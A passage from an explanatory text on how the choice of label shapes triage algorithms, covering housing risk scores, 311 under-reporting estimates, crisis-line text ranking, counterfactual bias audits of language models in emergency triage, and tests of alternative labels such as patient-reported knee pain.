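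The choice of weights matters because the models identify different people. The homelessness model has an AUROC of only 0.55 when used to predict psychiatric stays or frequent emergency visits. Someone has to decide how to weigh a year of homelessness against a psychiatric crisis, because that judgment can't be derived from records, however many there are.

Under the new weights, the share of women among single adults with the top score falls from 30% to 23%. Among the families most likely to get housing, the share headed by women falls from 83% to 71%. The county attributes this to a real difference in risk, since 38% of men and 26% of women had a recorded episode of homelessness within a year. It concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". But the label records only shelter stays and contact with outreach workers. If women more often stay with acquaintances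 or return to a violent partner, the label understates their need. The county does reserve some housing for victims of domestic violence, which protects part of this group.

The update also had to account for the tool's own influence on the data, since housing may prevent the events the tool predicts. County staff trained the models only on people who did not get housing, and gave extra weight to those who had been likely to get it. In the usual form of this method, if four out of five people with a given profile got housing, each person with that profile who did not would count five times. The predictions then estimate what would happen without housing, provided the recorded profile includes whatever led staff to house some people and not others.

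### People with thin records

The psychiatric and emergency labels come from Medicaid claims, so the county could train those two models on only 13,673 of its 18,008 assessments. A person with other insurance, or none, may have had a breakdown that the county has no record of.

For people with too little data, about 5% by the county's estimate, staff use a shorter questionnaire drawn from the VI-SPDAT. One test is whether the person has been in the county's database for at least 90 days. This identifies newcomers, and staff must also use the questionnaire for people who have lived elsewhere or are fleeing domestic violence. But the test misses longtime residents who had one contact with a benefits office years ago and have avoided public services since, so they get an ordinary score based on a nearly empty file.

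The fallback affected racial gaps. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, including Vaithianathan, compared housing services before and after the change of tool in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024). Under the VI-SPDAT, white clients had tended to score higher and had received services at a higher rate. AHA scores were similar across racial groups, but the gap in services did not shrink.

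White clients were about twice as likely to get the questionnaire, largely because the county had poorer data on them. Clients who answered it received the higher of their two results as their final score, which gave them an extra chance to score high. Cheng and colleagues found no evidence of a racial gap among people whom staff assessed from records alone, but a significant gap among those who answered the questionnaire. They attribute at least part of that gap to eligibility rules that favor veterans, disabled people and the long-term homeless.

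Allegheny County also runs a street team for people with severe psychiatric symptoms who cannot or will not use ordinary services. Its Department of Human Services accepts either a street assessment or a risk model as evidence that they are highly vulnerable. The department (2026) reports that many people in this group are nevertheless well known to providers. A model can identify those with long records, but workers have to look in person for people whom no agency knows.

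### Complaints as a measure of street problems

New York's 311 service line receives more than 3 million reports a year of problems such as fallen trees and potholes, and city departments use them to decide where to send inspectors and crews. A neighborhood's complaint count depends on how many problems it has and on how readily people report them. If residents of one neighborhood report 30% of its 100 damaged trees and residents of another report 75% of its 40, the city learns of 30 in each.

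Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that no analysis can separate the two explanations using only the first report of each problem. They solve this by using repeat reports, which cities often log to help decide which problems to deal with.

They assume that once a problem exists, reports of it arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day. The expected wait for the first report is then 1/λ days. Nobody can observe this wait directly, because nobody knows when the branch fell. But the first report proves that the problem exists, so the researchers start the clock at that moment and count only later reports by other people. They stop when the city inspects the problem or begins work, or after 100 days at most. For problem *i*, let *M* be the number of repeats, *s* the start of the window and *e* its end. If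 λ is the same for all problems of a given type, the best estimate is

λ = Σ*M*ᵢ / Σ(*e*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ).

Suppose two neighborhoods each have 10 reported trees, and each tree waits 20 days for an inspector, for a total of 200 tree-days. In the first neighborhood, people file 40 repeat reports in that time, so the reporting rate λ is 0.2 per tree per day and the average wait for a first report is 5 days. In the second, they file 10, so λ is 0.05 and the average wait is 20 days. Both have the same number of reported trees, but a dangerous branch in the second neighborhood hangs over the sidewalk for an average of 15 more days before the city learns of it. Estimating this delay doesn't require knowing how many trees are actually damaged.

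The window must be chosen carefully, because an analyst who stopped each count just before the second report would always count zero repeats, whatever the true rate. Inspectors may also come sooner when many people complain, which ties the length of the window to the rate. The paper's main theorem shows that the number of repeats can still be treated as a Poisson count with mean λ(*e* − *s*), as long as the end of the window depends on the rate only through the reports received so far. Standard regression can then estimate how λ varies with the type of problem, its severity and the neighborhood.

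### What the repeats revealed in New York

The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests New Yorkers made about street trees between June 2017 and June 2020. The table gives the estimated average wait for a first report.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree, medium risk | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, lower risk | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

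People reported dangerous problems much faster than minor ones, but residents of Queens took about twice as long as residents of Manhattan to report similar problems. Differences between smaller areas were larger, and residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems about three times as fast as those of Queens. Reporting was faster in places with more college graduates, higher incomes, denser populations and a larger share of white residents. Areas with more reported problems per tree had slightly lower reporting rates, so a city could not have found the neighborhoods that were slow to report by looking for low complaint counts.

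Delays in reporting add to delays in repair. For the most dangerous problems, the median time from occurrence to repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported quickly but then waited a long time for the city to respond. The Bronx therefore needs faster crews, and more advertising for 311 would do little there. In 2022 the parks department was considering whether to rank problems by when they were estimated to have started instead of when they were first reported, and whether to send inspectors to areas where residents report slowly, without waiting for complaints.

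Liu and colleagues also analyzed more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. Reporting rates again varied widely between neighborhoods, but some of their links with demographics differed from those in New York, so a correction developed for one city may not suit another.

The comparisons between neighborhoods are probably more reliable than the estimated waits in days. About two-thirds of the problems in the New York model fall into an extra category that attracts no repeat reports, and the wait calculation excludes this category. The method also assumes that people report independently and at the same rate before and after the first call. If neighbors stop calling once they hear that someone else has called, the estimate of λ will be too low. If some trees of the same type are easier to see than others, the reported trees will tend to be the more visible ones, so the true average wait will be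 longer than the estimate.

### Under-disclosure and under-reporting

Under-reporting of fallen trees is easier to measure because many people who don't know one another can report the same tree. Only one person can tell a housing interviewer that she sells her medication, and if shame or fear keeps her quiet the first time, it will probably keep her quiet the second. Repeat calls about a family have a similar flaw, since they may come from relatives in the same custody dispute, who are not independent witnesses. Liu and colleagues warn against using their method for private problems, such as bed bugs in an apartment.

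The two errors also need different remedies. A housing program knows that the person exists, so it can offer privacy, better questions and an interviewer the person trusts. Rewording a complaint form will not help a parks department find a tree that nobody has reported.

Allegheny's housing tool avoids most under-disclosure but introduces a form of under-reporting, because a person with no recorded crises may be well or may have stayed away from services. Counting repeat contacts does not distinguish the two cases. One man's four emergency visits all reflect his willingness to go to a hospital, and a neighbor who never goes has no visits to count. Linking more databases helps only if at least one of the agencies has had contact with the person.

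Deaths are the closest thing to a check that does not depend on people seeking help. Among people the old AHA score placed in its top three levels, 4.5% died, compared with 4.4% for the updated score, so the new label made practically no difference to finding people at high risk of death. Judging how well either version finds them would also require the death rate among low scorers. Even with that rate, this check would miss most suffering, which does not end in death within a year or two.

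A city can get a better check by having foresters inspect trees on randomly chosen streets, whether or not anyone has complained. For housing, clinicians could examine a random sample of people in shelters, encampments and parked cars, including those with empty files, and compare their findings with the scores. This would be slow and expensive, and some people would refuse, but it would produce evidence about the people whom both the questionnaire and the county's records tend to miss.

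## Controlled tests of triage by text: keywords, sentiment and language models

Software can rank written requests for help by their words, which could help crisis lines decide whom to answer first. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* reports that the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded to about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of incoming texts in 2020. Many platforms answer messages in the order they arrive, so a person in danger can wait behind people who are not.

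Ranking by text is also unusually easy to test. In a *counterfactual test*, a researcher gives software the same written case twice, with one detail changed, such as the patient's race, and compares the outputs. A hospital cannot repeat a patient's visit in this way.

### Two messages in a clinic's inbox

Suppose two patients write to a clinic on the same morning. One, who may be having a stroke, writes, "My left arm has felt heavy since breakfast and I keep dropping my cup. No hurry, and thanks for all you do." The other writes, "This is URGENT. I am sick to death of asking for my vaccination record. Your service is terrible."

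A *word list* moves a message up the queue if the message contains a term staff have chosen, such as "urgent", "bleeding" or "death". The complaint contains two of these terms, and the stroke message contains none. Adding "arm" would catch the stroke message, but it would also move up messages from patients whose arms are sore after a vaccination.

A *sentiment score* measures how positive or negative the language is. A simple version adds up values for individual words. If "thanks" is worth +2, "sick" and "death" −2 each and "terrible" −3, the stroke message scores +2 and the complaint −7. A queue that puts the most negative message first will keep the polite patient waiting. More elaborate software takes account of context, but it still measures tone, which is the wrong label for medical need. Even a perfect reading of tone would put the complaint first, because its author is angrier.

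Tone can be a reasonable label in a customer service queue if the company mainly wants to keep its customers and the angriest are the most likely to leave. Ranking by tone fails when the target is the harm a problem is causing. A calm note that the payment system has charged everyone twice would wait behind a furious one about a slow web page. And if writing "urgent" brings a faster answer, more customers will learn to write it, and the word will become less informative. To measure how often a live queue misranks tickets in these ways, a company would need staff to rate the seriousness of a sample of tickets without seeing the priority scores.

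Tone also varies between groups of writers. "Sick" is praise in some varieties of English, and a person writing in a second language may describe a serious problem in flat, simple words. A sentiment tool that scores words by one group's usage can give two people different priority for the same problem. A counterfactual test could detect this, although a tool that passed would still rank people by tone. The tester would write one complaint in several dialects, ask speakers of each whether the versions are equally serious, and compare the tool's scores.

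A *language model* is software trained on a very large body of text, and it can answer a direct question about which message is more urgent. It can connect sudden weakness in one arm with stroke even though "cup" is not on a keyword list.

### Crisis lines: from a word list to learned weights

Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) describes how the American service, whose volunteer counselors answer people by text message, moved away from a word list. When the service opened in 2013, staff chose 50 words largely by instinct, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". If any appeared in a texter's opening messages, the software highlighted the conversation in orange and moved it to the top of the queue. The software flagged a texter who wrote that they were depressed but not suicidal and missed one who wrote that they were walking toward the bridge.

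The replacement learned from past conversations. Its label was the counselor's judgment, recorded in a survey after each conversation, of whether the texter had been at high risk. The software weighted words and short phrases by *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how common the label is when a phrase *w* appears with how common it is overall:

PMI(*w*, high risk) = log [P(high risk | *w*) / P(high risk)].

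Suppose 2% of all texters are at high risk, compared with 4% of those who write "suicide" and 10% of those who name a painkiller. The weight is then log 2 (about 0.7) for "suicide" and log 5 (about 1.6) for the painkiller, so the painkiller counts for more. Phrases have their own weights, so "not suicidal" no longer has to count the same as "suicidal".

The real data showed a similar pattern. Nancy Lublin, then the service's chief executive, told Wollner (2017), in *To: Anyone. Help Me*, that the words "ibuprofen", "Advil" and "aspirin" were 16 times more likely than "suicide" to lead to a 911 call. By then the software used 9,000 words and word combinations drawn from 22 million messages, according to SPRC's *AI Figured out the Word People Text* (2017). The Living Library's *This emoji could mean your suicide risk is high, according to AI* summarizes a later analysis of 129 million messages,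 which gave a ratio of 4.4 for the pill emoji and two to three for terms such as "acetaminophen" and "800mg". These ratios cover different words and years, and none is precise enough to rely on. The direction makes sense, though, because many people who write about suicide are in no immediate danger, while someone who names a drug and a dose may already have taken it.

Crisis Text Line tested the 2017 version on more than 45,000 new conversations. The new version produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate. The reduction in misses matters most, and it was modest. If the word list had missed 30 of every 100 texters at high risk, the new version would have missed about 26. The reported accuracy of 90.2% is much less informative, because if 2% of texters were at high risk, software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

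A later version used neural networks, which can take a whole sentence into account. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that this version identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, missing about one in seven, and that the service could answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. The post gives no false alarm rate. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023), which used data from a regional text counseling service, also found that a neural model missed fewer at-risk clients than one based on word frequencies.

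These labels track danger much more closely than a list of frightening words does, but they are still proxies. Counselors contact emergency services when a texter cannot or will not plan for their own safety, so a 911 call partly reflects how the conversation went. A texter in equal danger who agrees to put the pills away has no rescue on record. Texters who give up before a counselor replies leave no survey, and they may be the ones the software ranked too low. The orange flag could also influence the label if counselors who see it ask more about suicide.

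Researchers sometimes simplify the task to get cleaner labels. *Text Psychometrics* compares texters who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe (2,152 in the test set) with those for whom the service started an emergency intervention (206). The comparison leaves out people in between, such as a texter with a plan whom a counselor calmed. These people are probably the hardest to rank in a live queue.

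*Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes software that assigns each post on the peer support forum ReachOut.com one of four triage levels. Moderators get a to-do list of unanswered posts in the top three levels. The list omits posts in the lowest level, so a serious post that the software puts there depends on other forum members to notice it.

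### Sorting a doctor's inbox

Patients also write to their doctors through online portals. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) orders the inbox using a model that repeatedly picks the more urgent of two patients. The model receives each message along with structured data from the patient's health record. This data could help with the stroke message, since a history of high blood pressure makes the heavy arm more worrying.

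Two models trained for the task ranked messages better on average than every alternative tested. But the researchers tested them only on pairs of messages in which the clinician's reply made clear which patient was more urgent. A real inbox contains many closer calls, and a clinician's reply can itself underestimate a problem. The researchers also left open whether the models over- or undertriage particular groups of patients. They point out that a strict ranking could keep a minor message at the bottom indefinitely as new ones arrive, and suggest including waiting time in the ranking.

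### A model with no declared label

An auditor of the care management software could find out that it predicted spending and then compare spending with illness. An auditor can't do the same with a general-purpose language model, because no outcome in its training is designated to stand for urgency. Its developer trains it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and then adjusts it, partly using people's ratings of its answers. When a hospital asks the model for a triage level, its answer draws on patterns in how people have written about urgent and less urgent patients. That writing includes sound medical teaching as well as text that repeats the prejudices of medical staff.

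In a 2024 study reported by Healthcare Dive, a language model picked the more urgent of two emergency patients in 89% of pairs. On a subset of those pairs, it did about as well as a doctor. A hospital cannot learn from that average which patients the model gets wrong, or whether an irrelevant phrase in the record would have changed the model's answer. Counterfactual tests can check the effect of such phrases.

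### Frequent visits and psychiatric history

One of the largest of these tests also used later outcomes. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the study, which Philip Jarrett and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to pair patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open models had to choose which patient to prioritize. With neutral clinical information, all three performed well above chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

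The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

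Stigmatizing descriptions also caused more harmful switches than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The comparison does not isolate tone, because some of that difference may come from the facts the wording conveyed. One neutral description was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and its stigmatizing counterpart was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which is a different medical situation. If anything, the second patient seems to be in more danger, so lowering their priority is hard to defend. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that stigmatizing language in clinical notes skews language models' decisions.

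### Details that should not change the level

In other tests, a model assigns patients a level on the Emergency Severity Index. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, gave 220 emergency records to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Zhang chose 32 details, including insurance, missed appointments and time in jail, and wrote a favorable and an unfavorable description of each. For three-quarters of the details, the two descriptions led to significantly different average levels. Chance alone would produce one or two such results among 32. Some other details moved the level in the same direction whether the description was favorable or unfavorable, suggesting that mentioning the topic may be enough to have an effect.

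The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same level of urgency, so the model could favor white patients even with race removed. Some details were medically relevant, though. One description mentioned long travel delays before reaching the hospital, which could matter to a patient whose condition was getting worse.

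Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on 352 real pediatric visits and 245 handbook cases. They recorded each model's answer to the clinical facts alone, then added one phrase about the child's circumstances. They instructed the models in the prompt to ignore such information. They dropped one model from the bias analysis because its answers to repeats of the same case varied too much. Among the other nine, the added phrase changed between 5% and 41% of answers on the pediatric cases. Neither larger models nor models trained on medical text were reliably less affected by the phrase.

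Many of these changes have nothing to do with disadvantage. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, stating that the patient spoke English changed 19.0% of answers, and stating that the patient needed an interpreter changed 25.9%. These rates don't show the direction of the changes. The English phrase usually made the rating less urgent, while the interpreter phrase usually made it more urgent. Similarly, mentioning stable housing lowered the urgency in 18.2% of cases and raised it in 0.6%, while mentioning homelessness raised it in 15.6%.

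The steadiest model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained on triage cases. Its rate of change was 5.3%, compared with 16.0% for the original. A model that ignored everything would also have a low rate, so the researchers added real danger signs. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the retrained model chose a more urgent level in every case. But it learned from the urgency levels nurses had assigned, so it may repeat any mistakes that nurses make consistently. Mentioning an overnight or weekend rush, which has no bearing on how ill a child is, also lowered the urgency it assigned in 10.5% of cases.

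### Changing race or gender

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) changed only the stated race in 120 real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess. They tested five models, with 1,440 pairs of readings for each. Switching between Black and white changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, and the Black version was usually rated more urgent. Llama rated the Black version more urgent in 99 of the changed readings and less urgent in 11. Phi-4 had the most even split, at 63 to 26.

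The models' answers were partly random, so some would have changed even without any bias. Random changes should fall about equally in each direction, so the difference between the two directions is a better measure of bias than the total number of changes. That difference was a net shift toward Black patients of 2.6% to 7.0% of readings.

Wang and colleagues then had five copies of each model discuss a case before settling on a level. They tried four arrangements for who could read whose answers. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the team's average level was more urgent for the Black version, by about 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. A gap of 0.05 equals moving one patient in 20 up one level. In one experiment the models also explained their decisions, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing team decisions mentioned race.

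Nurses in the Kaiser audit undertriaged Black patients more often, but more urgent ratings for Black patients would not go specifically to those whom nurses had underestimated. Such ratings would help some of them and move other people ahead of sicker patients. Wang and colleagues consider the gap harmful in either direction because the triage level depends on a label and emergency departments have limited capacity. They also found that the models had nearly equal accuracy on the two versions, so checking accuracy by race would not have revealed the problem.

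Tests of gender give less consistent results. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) changed the gender and first name in 9,346 cases from the same Boston hospital. The urgency level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Two other models were close to even, and Nemotron, whose answers changed most often, very slightly favored women.

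*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) found a much larger difference for one set of symptoms: a persistent headache, blurred vision, visual disturbances and morning nausea. In 630 trials, three models received the same description with different ages and genders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent young women to the emergency room in 6.7% of trials and men of the same age in 96.7%. The figures were 6.7% and 66.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 0% and 23.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65 the difference disappeared.

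The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a condition of raised pressure in the skull that is most common in women of childbearing age. For men, the possible diagnoses still included a tumor or other mass. It is reasonable to use gender as evidence of which diagnosis is likelier, but it is a mistake to base urgency on the likeliest diagnosis when a more dangerous one remains possible. Wong's result is convincing for these symptoms, but it comes from a single description, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with other complaints.

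### Why the directions differ

| Test | What changed | Answers affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT Southwestern | Heavy emergency use or psychiatric history | Up to 9.5% | Away from the patient who got worse |
| Aljohani and colleagues | A phrase about circumstances | 5% to 41% | Varies by model and phrase |
| Wang and colleagues | Race | 6.2% to 10.6% | Usually more urgent for Black patients |
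| Young and Matthews | Gender and first name | 9.9% to 43.8% | Varies by model |

Some of these results conflict less than they appear to. The UT Southwestern team found no consistent harm from race, while Wang and colleagues found that the Black version was usually rated more urgent. But the UT Southwestern test added details to the description of the patient who later deteriorated and counted only switches away from that patient. If the word "Black" raises a patient's priority, adding it would keep that patient first, and the test would record no harm.

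The results also depend on the baseline. Aljohani and colleagues compared each phrase with no phrase, so even "speaks English" could cause a shift. Wang and colleagues compared two versions that each stated a race, which removes the effect of mentioning race. The form of the question can also change the result. A tiny change in the model's assessment can reverse a choice between two similar patients, but a rating on a five-level scale changes only if the assessment crosses into another level.

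The studies disagree more sharply on psychiatric history. It lowered patients' priority in the UT Southwestern study, but in Aljohani and colleagues' test of the original Qwen2.5-7B it raised the urgency in 14.2% of cases and lowered it in only 1.7%. The patients were children in one study and came from general emergency records in the other, and the models and wording also differed. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Without a declared label, there is little reason to expect different models to have learned the same tendencies.

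Zhang, Young and Matthews, Wang and colleagues and the UT Southwestern team all used records from Beth Israel Deaconess, so their agreement on any point is weaker evidence than agreement among studies from separate hospitals. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, instead used French data to measure bias in triage staff. They trained a language model to copy triage decisions at Bordeaux University Hospital, then changed the patient's gender. According to Young and Matthews, the model gave women a less urgent level about 2.1% more often than men with identical presentations.

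### Removing a detail or telling the model to ignore it

Instructions to be fair have worked poorly. Aljohani and colleagues' prompt listed the information to ignore, yet some models still changed two in five answers. Wang and colleagues told the model that made each team's final decision to be fair, then tried removing all mention of race from what it read. Neither step changed the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, because the levels recommended by the other models already contained the difference. Asking every model to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

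Removing personal details before any model sees them works better. When Young and Matthews left out name, age and gender, Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in only 0.5% of pairs, about as often as when it was given the same case twice. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, removing race from the start eliminated the gap by definition and barely affected accuracy.

Some of the details this remedy removes are medically useful, and some that remain carry the same information as the ones removed, like the ambulance in Zhang's study. A model without access to race can still predict the wrong target. The care management software did not use race, so it would have passed a race-swap test, yet it ranked Black patients below white patients who were less ill.

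### Chatbots that advise the public

People also ask chatbots how quickly they need care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for health questions, in January 2026 and soon reported that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an early test led by Ashwin Ramaswamy. Three doctors agreed on the right urgency for 60 written cases. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions that varied race, gender, barriers to care and whether someone had played down the symptoms.

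The best-known result of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) is that the chatbot undertriaged 52% of emergencies. According to the supplementary tables, that figure comes from 33 of 64 responses about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot missed no emergencies in another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. For problems that people could safely watch at home, it advised seeing a doctor in 65% of responses.

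Race and gender had no significant effect on undertriage, but the analysis included only 35 undertriaged responses and could have missed a moderate effect. In borderline cases, a remark playing down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

The chatbot's suicide warnings were even stranger. In one case, a person had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. A crisis-support message appeared in all 16 versions that described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included laboratory results and vital signs. The message never appeared in two other cases with an identified method. Crisis Text Line's original word list had also failed to distinguish talk about suicide from immediate danger, but its errors were easy to explain.

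Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test itself caused much of the undertriage. The original prompt allowed no clarifying questions and required models to answer with one of four letters. The researchers gave the same 60 cases to six other models in four formats. On the four emergency cases, undertriage was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the models answered in free text, and 21% when they read a natural message but had to answer with a letter.

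The free-text figure is high because of how the answers were scored. In every free-text answer counted as undertriage, the model had recommended same-day care. The scale had no same-day option, so these answers were scored as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "go to the emergency room now". Many answers also told the patient to seek emergency care if a further sign was present. A person could check for that sign, but a single written exchange doesn't allow follow-up. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

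Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they cannot show that its errors came from the format. The asthma errors are still worrying because some of the chatbot's explanations described warning signs and then advised waiting. But the 52% figure should not serve as an estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies among its users.

### From written cases to live care

A written case contains only what its author or an earlier nurse chose to record, but a nurse at the bedside can see that someone is gray and sweating, ask another question, or check again after ten minutes. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* that most evaluations of language models for triage use simulated or curated cases. Even tests built on real records use a fixed summary, so they cannot show whether a follow-up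 question would have exposed an error.

A changed answer can affect a patient only if it changes what staff do. A nurse may overrule the model, or a standing rule may get the patient a rapid test anyway, as with heart attacks at Kaiser. The overall effect also depends on how often the trigger occurs. If 5% of patients had a record of heavy emergency use and the model switched its answer in 9.4% of close comparisons involving them, it would make this mistake in about 0.5% of all close comparisons. The harm would still fall repeatedly on the same people, because the phrase stays in their records.

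Comparing pairs of patients is simpler than triaging a waiting room where dozens of people arrive, improve or leave. Counterfactual tests also change only one detail at a time. A real patient may have a psychiatric history, unstable housing and many earlier visits, and their combined effect could be larger or smaller than their separate effects suggest. A silent test on a hospital's own arrivals, like the one for sepsis alerts, would include such patients.

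## Tests of better labels and of measured benefit

In calculations, relabeling the care management software cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. A health system can often find a better label in its existing records, but for some conditions only the patient can provide one.

### Asking patients how much their knees hurt

Doctors often grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from factors outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, or from damage inside the knee that the grade doesn't reflect. The cause matters for treatment because surgery and physical therapy can only help with problems in the knee.

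In 2021, researchers trained a neural network to predict knee pain from X-rays alone, using the patient's own pain score for that knee as the label instead of a radiologist's grade. They trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others. In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1.

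| Pain gap | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 8% | 30% |

Reported pain is an imperfect label for joint damage because stress and mood also affect it. But an X-ray does not show whether someone is under stress, so the network could learn mainly the part of the pain that has a visible cause in the knee. It could also have outperformed the grade by recognizing a patient's race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers checked for this and found that the network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups. They could not identify which image features the network used, and its predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

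Both the label and the composition of the training data mattered. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

The researchers then estimated who might qualify for a knee replacement if surgeons considered patients with both severe pain and severe arthritis. They replaced the grade with the network's score and kept the number of knees rated severe the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. However, no surgeon used the score to choose patients, and no trial had shown that the benefit of surgery depends on how the X-ray looks. The new label probably reflects damage that the old one missed, but it is unknown whether surgery would relieve these patients' pain.

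### Testing for an outcome the score should not predict

The knee researchers could compare two labels because they had patients' pain scores. An organization may have only rough proxies for its target, none good enough to serve as the correct answer. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for this situation. The organization names one or more acceptable proxies and an "impermissible" outcome, which the score should not predict. A score has *discriminant validity* if it predicts the acceptable proxies better than the impermissible outcome.

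Coston's main example is a law school that wants to admit applicants who will do well. A simple model scores applicants by using admission test results and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable proxies are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Coston tests the score against two impermissible outcomes, gender and race, with race recorded only as white or nonwhite.

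The analyst first converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome, using data held back for the purpose. For each student, the analyst then calculates how wrong each probability was, commonly as −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. With three acceptable proxies and one impermissible outcome, each student has four errors, which the analyst ranks from smallest (1) to largest (4). If the score predicted all four outcomes equally well, the impermissible outcome would average a rank of 2.5. The score passes if the impermissible outcome's average rank is above 2.5 by more than chance would explain.

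The law school score passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students, but failed it for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. Coston also tested a model trained to hide race, and it failed too.

A weakness in the ranking makes these results hard to interpret. About 93% of the students were white. With a useless score, the analyst would give every student a 93% chance of being white, and the error for each white student would be −log(0.93), or 0.07. The analyst would also give every student about a 50% chance of above-median grades, for an error of 0.69. Race would therefore look well predicted for most students even if the score were a random number. By similar arithmetic, a random number would probably pass the gender test, because the students were split much more evenly by gender.

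AUROC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, supports the concern about the original model. That model's score had an AUROC of 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.65 for final grades and 0.76 for passing the bar. The failure of the model trained to hide race is much less informative, because its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with race. An organization using this test should therefore also run it on a random score, to see what result the base rates alone produce.

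A hospital could adapt the test by treating high spending as the impermissible outcome and several measures of illness as acceptable proxies. Passing would show only that the score predicted those measures better than it predicted spending. Coston stresses that a score can pass by accurately predicting an acceptable proxy that is a poor measure of the target. Failing counts as inconclusive because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

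### Comparing candidate labels before deployment

AEquity, a tool introduced in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, helps developers choose among possible labels before building a full system. It compares how hard each group's records are to learn, using an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. For each group under each candidate label, the developer trains the network on larger and larger samples and uses the rate at which the reconstruction improves to estimate how many examples the group requires. If this estimate differs greatly between the Black and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk, they are probably different kinds of patients, and the label may not mean the same thing for both groups.

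The researchers tested AEquity on 1,024 records from the care management data, about 3% of those available. Among patients marked as high-risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group required about 40% more examples than the other. With the number of active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The results from this small sample therefore agreed with the original audit, which had found the chronic-condition label to be less biased.

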